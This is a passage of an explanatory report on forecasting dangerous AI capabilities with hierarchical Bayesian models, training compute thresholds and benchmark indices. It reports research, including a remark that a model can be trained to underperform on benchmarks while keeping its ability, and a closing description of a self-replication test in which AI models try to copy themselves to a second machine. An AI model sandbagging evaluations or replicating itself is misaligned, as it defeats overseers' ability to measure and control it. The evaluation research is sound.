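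Suppose individual spreads of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 fit the data in the example equally well. Before the test, they give chances of 25%, 31% and 36% that the success rate exceeds one half. Their average is close to the 31% that the plug-in method gives. The two methods differ more for extreme outcomes. Fixing the spread at 0.8 gives a 0.4% chance of a success rate above 90%, while averaging over the three spreads gives 0.9%, because the largest spread contributes most of the extreme cases. Empirical Bayes therefore tends to understate the chance that an AI model will far exceed expectations, especially with few AI models or families.

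The plug-in method can also fail outright when there are only a handful of families. The most probable value of the family spread is then sometimes exactly zero, even though the families really differ, and the method would treat ten fine-tunes from one family as ten unrelated AI models. A prior that favours moderate values of the spread keeps zero from being treated as certain.

Cai and colleagues used the plug-in method to estimate family effects, but allowed for uncertainty in the fitted quantities when they calculated their forecast ranges. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, chose full Bayes for a study of 54 AI models, because estimated spreads can be unstable when many combinations are missing from the results. They also point out that priors cannot replace missing comparisons. If testers examined only one AI model from each family, for example, nobody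 can tell from the results whether an unusually high score reflects the family or the individual model. The fit will still give a value for each spread, but the priors will determine how the total is divided between them.

Full Bayes usually relies on simulation. A program draws thousands of combinations of a, b, the spreads and the effects, favoring values that fit the data and the priors well. For a new AI model, the analyst takes each combination, draws a random individual effect and, if necessary, a random family effect, and calculates a success rate. The share of these rates above one half is the estimated chance that the AI model crosses the threshold.

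### Few or no successes

The shrinkage formula in the constructed example does not work when an AI model fails every attempt at a test. The logit of 0% is minus infinity, so the test has no usable observed logit or standard error.

Zero successes in ten trials still puts a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26% on the success rate, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The reasoning is the same as for the 15 smallest AI models in the self-replication study. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and getting it below 1% would take 299. Some software, such as the package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

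A hierarchical model can handle ten failures in ten trials if it uses the Binomial distribution directly. In the constructed example, this result would lower the estimated success rate from 38% to 12%, and the probability that the rate exceeds one half from 31% to about 0.1%. Pooling can make such a result less reassuring. Here the 95% upper bound would be 29%, slightly higher than without pooling, because other AI models with the same index often succeed.

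A different problem, called separation, arises when the outcome is yes or no and the predictor perfectly divides the yes cases from the no cases. Suppose AI models with indices of 130 and 140 stay below a danger threshold, while those with indices of 150 and 160 cross it. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the slope by maximising the probability of all four results. For a curve centred at 145, that probability is 49% with a slope of 2, 85% with a slope of 5 and 99% with a slope of 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite.

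Separation is most likely when dangerous results are scarce, but it can also happen in large data sets. Gelman and colleagues found it in a survey of the 1964 US presidential election, in which no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate. Their software still printed a finite coefficient, but its value depended only on when the calculation stopped. Some analysts drop predictors until the calculation works, which usually discards the most useful ones.

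Gelman and colleagues proposed a weakly informative prior instead. An analyst first rescales each numerical predictor to have a standard deviation of 0.5, then gives its coefficient a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5. A Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve but allows occasional very large values. They reasoned that a typical change in a predictor rarely shifts the logit by more than 5, which is enough to take a probability from 1% to 50%. In a comparison across many data sets, models with Cauchy priors predicted withheld cases better than models with the normal and Laplace priors in existing software.

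Such a prior always yields a finite slope, but in a small data set it can determine much of the estimate. In Gelman and colleagues' example, a toxicity experiment on 20 animals at four doses, the ordinary estimate of the slope was 10.2 (standard error 6.4), and their prior reduced it to 5.4 (standard error 2.2). They prefer the smaller value because they consider a slope of 10 implausible, but 20 animals are too few to show which value is closer to the truth.

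The prior matters most where the data have gaps. In the example with four AI models, the results don't show how suddenly the danger appears between indices of 140 and 150, so whether an AI model at 143 looks nearly safe or quite uncertain depends on the prior. A prior centred on zero also treats a falling curve as just as plausible as a rising one, which is a strange assumption about how hacking skill relates to general capability. An analyst can choose a prior that favours rising curves, but should repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and publish the range of answers.

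### HiBayES and other analyses of real tests

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute apply these methods to results from AI evaluations. They present a framework and software package for full Bayesian analysis, designed to work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They argue that safety thresholds need probabilities, because a score alone gives no guidance on close calls. If a company sets its limit at 25% correct, an AI model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%.

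The first analysis covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, with 95% ranges only a few percentage points wide. A simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the coding and reasoning rates, which is more sensible if both subjects matter equally.

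Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between subjects a narrow prior, a half-normal with a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale, which puts 95% of the probability on spreads below 0.2. Yet the logits for coding and reasoning are about 1.8 apart. The data include thousands of questions, so the prior barely affects these two estimates. But a forecast for a third subject with no results would depend heavily on the spread and would probably be too confident. A wider prior would be better for predicting untested AI models with the same equations.

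A second analysis compares the same AI model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reasoning. Standard significance tests also show that GPT-4o does better on one benchmark in each subject. The hierarchical model shows more clearly that the gap is larger in coding. Pooling moves individual benchmark estimates only slightly toward their subject's average because there is so much data.

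The third analysis is closer to dangerous-capability testing. It uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with four AI models and about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the AI models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A Binomial distribution with one shared success rate predicts mixed results on far more tasks. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a Beta-Binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, and it predicted the data better. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but showed no clear benefit for o1 on the hardest tasks.

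None of the three analyses uses training compute, release date or a general capability index as a predictor. Luettgau and colleagues mention, as future work, predicting how an untested AI model will perform from earlier models in its family. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter account for general readers, suggests using automated benchmarks to predict how much AI would help people in controlled studies. Cai and colleagues include size, training data and family effects in one set of equations, but apply them to ordinary benchmarks. The full equations at the start of this section therefore combine parts that researchers have tried separately.

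A hierarchical model of real evaluations may also need effects for the test conditions. Hardy and colleagues analysed almost 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks with 13 scaffolds, the software that gives an AI model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. They scored the reliability of the resulting rankings, with 1 being perfect. Across these benchmarks, reliability was at least 0.94 for rankings of particular combinations of AI model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the AI models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the AI model rankings by at most 0.10, because the same few scaffolds would still affect every result. The standard error of 0.78 in the constructed example reflects only chance variation in the 11 trials. More trials would reduce it, but would not correct the estimate if the testers used a poor scaffold.

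*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller role for scaffolds. The researchers compared eight statistical models of agents' success on scientific tasks and kept the one that best predicted withheld results. Differences in reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and scaffolds for 1.5%. But they tested only three AI models with two scaffolds, too few to show how much scaffolds matter in general. Hardy and colleagues' wider range is a better guide for an analyst combining results from different testers.

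Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, also criticise methods that estimate one system's ability relative to a population, as pooling does, because the estimate can change whenever new systems join the population. They prefer to infer each system's abilities from its own results on tasks with known demands. For 68 entrants in a virtual navigation contest, they used features such as the size and distance of a reward to estimate navigation and vision separately. This approach requires many varied tasks and a good account of what makes each one difficult, which testers of dangerous capabilities often lack.

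The constructed example shows that the objection matters in practice. Suppose that results from newer AI models raise the predicted logit at an index of 150 from −0.5 to +0.5, with the same uncertainty. The AI model that succeeded in 2 of 11 trials then has an estimated success rate of 32% instead of 24%, and its chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 3% to 11%, even though it has not changed and nobody has tested it again. This revision is right if the newer AI models are comparable and wrong otherwise. An evaluator can show the effect of pooling by publishing the test result alone next to the pooled estimate.

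## Training compute as a predictor

An analyst can make a forecast before an AI model exists by using training compute in the hierarchical equations instead of a general capability index. In the best experiment so far, performance rose steadily with compute among AI models with the same post-training. The evidence is much weaker for closed frontier systems, whose developers keep their methods private.

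### Known early and hard to fake

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure for identifying AI models that need a closer look. Developers know it before training starts, and companies that rent out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to fake, because a developer that cuts it without improving its methods ends up with a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping its real ability.

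Compute also puts every AI model on one scale. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 of them about a year at full speed. Analysts normally use the logarithm of compute, because equal gains in performance tend to require multiplying compute by the same factor.

### Over-trained AI models

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer can use the same compute to train a large AI model on little data or a small one on a lot. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss, or error in predicting text, for a given amount of compute. Many developers train on far more tokens per parameter because small AI models are cheaper to run. These over-trained AI models are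 good for their size but worse than their training compute would suggest.

Adjusted compute corrects for this. It is the compute that an AI model with the best ratio would need to reach the same loss. A simplified formula, constructed here for explanation, takes the part of the loss that training can remove to be proportional to

N^(−0.35) + (D/20)^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The analyst calculates this sum for the real AI model, finds the size n at which an AI model with 20 tokens per parameter has the same sum, and takes 6 × n × 20n as the adjusted compute. The table applies the formula to four open-weight AI models, using sizes and token counts from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

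| AI model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 4,800 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 125 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 405B | 37 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B look almost identical before the adjustment but differ by a factor of four after it. The formula treats every token as equally useful, so it doesn't account for differences in data quality. It also requires parameter and token counts, which developers of closed frontier systems rarely publish.

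### What the compute figure leaves out

For closed AI models, even the unadjusted figure is usually an outside estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP by multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, the ratio industry insiders had suggested. Random errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted curve. If the true values of log compute have a standard deviation of 1 (a factor of ten) and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a factor of about three), the slope comes out 20% too low. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope comes out 50% too low. Frontier models tend to have similar compute and poor estimates of it, both of which lower the fitted slope.

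Post-training is a larger omission. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve an AI model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, although it usually took only about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, the main run. Those figures date from 2024, before reasoning models made large reinforcement-learning runs common. In the first section's table of invented numbers, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of danger by six, so this improvement would multiply them by 3.5 to 10. An AI model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would go from a 33% chance of having the dangerous capability to between 64% and 84%, with almost no change in its training compute.

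Training compute also excludes the computation an AI model uses while working on a task, which strongly affected success in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies distillation as another gap, since a distilled AI model can have similar capabilities to the original using much less compute.

### The political persuasion experiments

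Hackenburg and colleagues tested how the persuasiveness of AI models changes with training compute when post-training stays the same. Their three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

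For the comparison by scale, the researchers gave a set of open-weight Qwen and Llama models identical chat training on 100,000 example conversations. The other AI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, came with whatever post-training their developers had chosen. The analysis first estimated each AI model's persuasive effect and then fitted a Bayesian regression to those estimates:

expected effect = sₖ + b × log₁₀(training compute)

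Here sₖ is a separate baseline for experiment k, and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The predictor is pre-training FLOP, unadjusted for better algorithms, although the researchers call it "effective compute", a term that others use for adjusted figures. They also tried a curve that could bend, but it did not predict withheld results significantly better than the straight line.

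| AI models in the regression | Points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same chat training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

*Science* published the study by Hackenburg and colleagues later in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The three slopes are unchanged in the accepted text, and the gap between the last two groups is 1.39 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72.

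The gap is most likely due to confounding. Post-training affects persuasiveness, and the developers' own versions differ in post-training as well as in compute. A regression that leaves out post-training attributes some of its effect to compute. If a tenfold increase in compute really adds 1.83 points in both groups, a slope of 0.32 means that the larger models' post-training was worse for persuasion, by about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

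Two versions of GPT-4o show how large the effect of post-training can be. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, and the difference was 3.50 points when one experiment compared them directly. The researchers assume that both versions had the same pre-training compute. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 3.5 points would take about 160 times as much. The March version also moved opinions more than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points), which had an estimated 5.5 times its compute, and Grok-3 (9.05 points), which had an estimated 12 times.

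Differences in how much information AI models give probably account for much of the variation in how persuasive they are. Models persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, and the number of claims explained 75% of the variation among models with developers' own post-training. Post-training can change how many claims a model makes without changing its training compute.

The low slope could have other explanations. The returns to compute may shrink at the frontier, since the largest AI model with the uniform chat training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok-3 used perhaps 12 times that. Errors in the compute estimates would also flatten the slope. Seven systems are too few to tell these explanations apart.

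Model family may also confound the slope of 1.83. All the uniformly trained models above 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP were Llamas and most of the smaller ones were Qwens, so some of the apparent effect of compute could be a difference between families. Adding a family effect to the equations would allow for this, but the estimate would be uncertain because the families overlap so little in compute. Over-training also affects the slope. On the constructed scale of adjusted compute, the distance from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Llama 3 405B grows from 3.7 to 4.7 orders of magnitude, so a line between those two models would be about a fifth flatter.

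The estimate of 1.83 is the better starting point for an analyst who wants to know what extra compute does with everything else fixed. Forecasting a frontier developer's next release is a different problem, because the developer will choose its own post-training. Starting from the frontier average of 10.6 points, the forecast after a tenfold increase in compute is 12.2 with the pooled slope and 10.9 with the slope for developers' own versions. Uncertainty in the second slope alone gives the 10.9 forecast a range of 9.4 to about 12.5. The forecast also needs to allow for wide variation between individual models, although the GPT-4o pair somewhat exaggerates this variation because the researchers singled out the pair as a striking case.

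Hackenburg and colleagues also built systems for persuasion. Their most effective method used another model to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the most promising one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times its training compute. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the scoring model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the whole system depended on far more training compute than Llama's alone.

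### From likelihood to accuracy

Early attempts to predict benchmark scores from compute did poorly, partly because an AI model's answer to a test question changes abruptly from wrong to right, whereas average persuasion across thousands of people can change smoothly with compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem through the steps that produce a multiple-choice score, using five families of small open AI models and twelve benchmarks.

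An AI model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To score a multiple-choice question, a program takes the probability of the correct answer, compares it with those of the other options, and marks the question right if it is the highest. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly compute correlated with the result of each step, for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the comparison with the other options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the correlations weakened again when answers were counted as right or wrong. Other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

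Predicting a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions requires predicting the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The probability of the correct answer has tripled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

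This finding concerned individual questions and did not rule out all forecasts from compute. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks. In July 2024, Meta reported a two-step forecast of Llama 3 405B's accuracy on ARC Challenge. The company used compute to predict the likelihood of correct answers, then used results from smaller AI models to convert that likelihood to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low.

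A danger threshold adds another yes-or-no step, which discards more information. An analyst can keep some of that information by fitting the curve to a finer outcome, such as the number of steps completed in a simulated network attack, and then calculating the chance of crossing the threshold. Likelihoods would be finer still, but developers of closed AI models often do not provide them.

### Legal thresholds

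Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer can rebut this by showing that its AI model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate an AI model below the threshold using other criteria, such as its number of users. In statistical terms, crossing the threshold raises the starting probability of systemic risk enough to justify an investigation, and further evidence can change the conclusion either way. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

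The EU's compute total differs from the predictor used in the persuasion experiments. Heim and Koessler point out that the Act's recitals count compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. They would count only pre-training, because scaling laws describe pre-training compute and because developers would otherwise have to recalculate the total for every fine-tuned version. An analyst who combines compute figures from different sources has to check which definition each one follows.

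California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three give heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law took effect in January 2026, according to KPMG, and the other two take effect in January 2027. New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought its law close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A model trained with less compute than the threshold falls outside these laws, however capable it is.

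The laws use compute to determine who has to assess the danger, which they define separately as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In October 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal bill with a similar test of harm. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block the release of an AI model that posed an imminent risk on that scale.

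David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that an AI safety bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Leading AI models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), and Sacks argues that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

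### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, but not as a measure of danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. In a simple chain where each quantity depends only on the one before, the correlations multiply, so three correlations of 0.9 give a correlation of 0.73 between compute and risk, and three of 0.7 give 0.34. They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs.

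Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also often beat much larger ones. Hooker's examples compare parameters, which can mislead, because a small model trained on a lot of data may have used just as much compute. But at least one example also holds when the models are compared by compute. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which used about five times as much compute, or 27 times as much on the constructed scale that adjusts for over-training. The adjustment widens the compute gap, which suggests that better data and methods were responsible for Llama's advantage.

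Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of a threshold. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, as developers need less compute for a given capability, and the laws let regulators adjust the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in those models first.

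That reply works better for false alarms than for misses, because testing can clear a harmless AI model above the compute threshold, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested. Suppose developers release 100 AI models, 60 trained with 10²³ FLOP, 30 with 10²⁴ and 10 with 10²⁵, and each model's chance of being dangerous is the one given for its compute in the first section's invented table.

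| Lowest compute that triggers testing | AI models tested | Dangerous ones tested | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 | 17.5 | 4.6 |

The higher compute threshold misses two thirds of the dangerous models because there are so many smaller models. This result depends on how steeply the odds that a model is dangerous rise with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied those odds by 100 instead of 6, with the same 75% chance at 10²⁵ FLOP, the higher threshold would catch 89% of the dangerous models. A compute threshold could therefore work well for a capability that only the largest models have, but badly for one that post-training can add to a small model.

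Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a percentile of the AI models released each year, applied to an index of several measures rather than compute alone. But if every AI model becomes more dangerous, a percentile threshold rises too, so a model that would have required scrutiny one year could escape it the next. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests track risk more closely than compute does, but such tests cost more and are possible only once training is under way.

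Compute thresholds may also change the relationship between compute and capability that they rely on. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. Heim and Koessler regard more efficient training as ordinary progress, not evasion. The motive makes little difference to a forecaster. If developers with the most efficient methods aim to stay just under 10²⁵ FLOP, models just below that threshold will be more capable than their compute suggests, and a curve fitted to earlier releases will underestimate them.

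## General benchmark scores as a predictor

Testers measure benchmark scores on the finished AI model, so the scores reflect much of what training compute leaves out, including data quality and post-training. To use them, an analyst has to reduce dozens of scores to one or a few numbers, then test how well those numbers predict performance on a dangerous task.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

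An observational scaling law relates performance on a difficult task to general capability, using existing AI models instead of a series trained for the purpose. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts with the scores of 77 AI models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, in subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

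Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, so the table's eight columns hold less information than eight unrelated scores would. Principal component analysis condenses them into a few weighted sums, called components. The first component uses the weights that spread the AI models out as much as possible, and each later one does the same with the variation that remains. Here the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all eight scores, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. The others mostly reflect mathematics and coding.

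Two equations then connect training compute to the target task. With a single component, they are:

S = ν + θ × log₁₀(training compute)

logit of the success rate = α + β × S

S is the AI model's component score. Each family has its own ν and θ, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute, but α and β are the same for every AI model. Among families with consistent training methods, the first equation accounted for more than 90% of the variation within a family (R² > 0.9).

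Suppose that α is −3, β is 2, and two AI models trained with 10²³ FLOP have component scores of 1 and 1.5. Their predicted success rates are 27% and 50%, whereas a regression on compute alone would predict the same rate for both. If the weaker model's family gains 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, a model in that family would need 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to match the stronger one. Ruan and colleagues use this conversion to express a model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it. The second equation requires only benchmark scores, so it also works for closed AI models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret.

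To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to the 47 AI models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. The targets included tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly with scale, such as unscrambling words. For arithmetic tasks, they fitted the equations only to AI models with a quarter of that compute or less, because larger ones already had nearly perfect scores. The components predicted the larger models' results much more accurately than compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer AI models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

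Tests of AI agents are closer to dangerous-capability evaluations. Predictions for the strongest AI models were accurate here too, and they relied heavily on programming scores. But this is much weaker evidence, because the only withheld models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

The same approach can estimate how much elicitation raises scores. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to scores on school mathematics problems with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the AI model writes out its reasoning. The gap between the curves grew with general capability, and they could predict the gap for strong AI models from the results of weak ones. An evaluation with poor prompts or tools could therefore underestimate the strongest AI models the most.

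They also found that 12 well-chosen AI models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. They chose the 12 by minimising the expected prediction error over the whole table, which worked much better than choosing at random. Choosing models this way would be useful for a hacking evaluation that testers can afford to run on only a dozen AI models.

### How the ECI links easy and hard benchmarks

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, and Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs. Such a table is impossible to get for several years of AI progress, because testing a current frontier system on a benchmark that was hard in 2021 reveals little, and an AI model from 2021 would score zero on a current benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can handle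 missing scores. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of a full table.

Their statistical model predicts each score from three quantities:

logit of the score = slope × (ability − difficulty)

An AI model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark has a high slope if its tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes an AI model from failing most of them to passing most. A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

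Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. One AI model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the hard one, which puts its ability 2 units below. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units harder. A newer AI model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%, which puts its ability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Its ability is therefore 5 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and it would score about 99% there.

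Epoch AI published the scores below with an early version of the index. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems, and FrontierMath contains much harder mathematics. A dash means the data set had no score.

| AI model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
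| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 share no test in this table, but the AI models between them connect the three tests. Some of these links are weak. GPT-4 scored 1% on the competition problems, so they were far too hard for it, but a score that low gives little information about how much too hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that this problem makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few AI models have done well on them yet.

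The index also predicts results that are not part of it. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work autonomously, measures their time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from ability, using about 60% of the AI models with both figures, and kept the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Two well-known benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average.

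A single ability score still doesn't show what an AI model specialises in. Claude models did better than their ability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In the hierarchical equations, the family and individual effects should account for such differences. If coding skill helps with hacking, an analyst should expect, before seeing any hacking results, that those effects will be positive for some developers' AI models.

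### A scale with no natural unit

The zero and unit of the ECI are conventions. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty in Ho and colleagues' equation leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. This does no harm in a regression, because the coefficients adjust to whatever scale the analyst uses.

Comparing the sizes of two gaps on the scale is a more serious problem. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. A different family of curves could fit the scores about as well and keep the AI models in nearly the same order, but stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another.

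For a forecast inside the range of tested AI models, this makes little difference. Outside it, the choice of scale can change the answer. Suppose that results for AI models with indices from 130 to 150 fit the line

logit of danger = −3 + 0.2 × (index − 150)

The line gives a new AI model at 160 a 27% chance of being dangerous. On another scale that matches this one up to 150, the same AI model might be at 155, which would give a 12% chance, or at 165, which would give 50%. Results from the older AI models can't show which scale is right. An analyst can at least repeat the forecast with a different curve in the index and report how much the result changes.

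Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so an AI model's index value can change slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone publishing a forecast should record which version of the index they used.

### Is the index just measuring size?

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined it using results from 4,395 open AI models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The first principal component accounted for at least 73% of the variation in every case, and in a typical case it correlated with the number of parameters (R² = 0.53). Kearns concludes that using this component to measure ability confuses ability with model size.

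Kearns also criticizes principal component analysis for not accounting for measurement error. If some AI models score lower on a benchmark because of its format, the analysis treats this as a lack of ability. A latent factor model avoids this by splitting each score into a part due to shared abilities, called factors, and an error specific to that test. But an ordinary latent factor model also produced one dominant factor related to the AI models' size. Kearns therefore added the number of parameters as a predictor of ability, and three factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

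The important comparison for forecasting is how well each method predicts scores on a task that was not used to estimate the AI models' abilities. Kearns withheld one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted the withheld task's scores for the bottom 80% of models, and used that fit to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Predictor | Average squared error for the top 20% |
|---|---|
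| Number of parameters alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Latent factors combined with size | 1.16 |

Kearns's results do not show that latent factors forecast better than components. The latent factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but 19 flips of a fair coin would give at least 12 heads about 18% of the time. One task accounts for 70% of the difference in average error, and Kearns's significance test gave a p-value of 0.64.

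The components contain more than size, since predicting from size alone gave more than twice the error. General capability rises with size, as expected, and a forecaster has no reason to remove that part of the signal. The correlation is a problem only when someone puts compute and a general capability index into the same regression and wants to interpret the two coefficients separately.

### Self-replication and LiveBench scores

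None of the tasks discussed so far was dangerous in itself. Pan and colleagues compared general scores directly with a dangerous capability, self-replication, by giving each of 32 AI models ten attempts at it. An attempt succeeded if a copy of the AI model and its agent software ran on a second machine and responded to a greeting. The researchers gave the models the login details for obtaining that machine but no instructions for making the copy.

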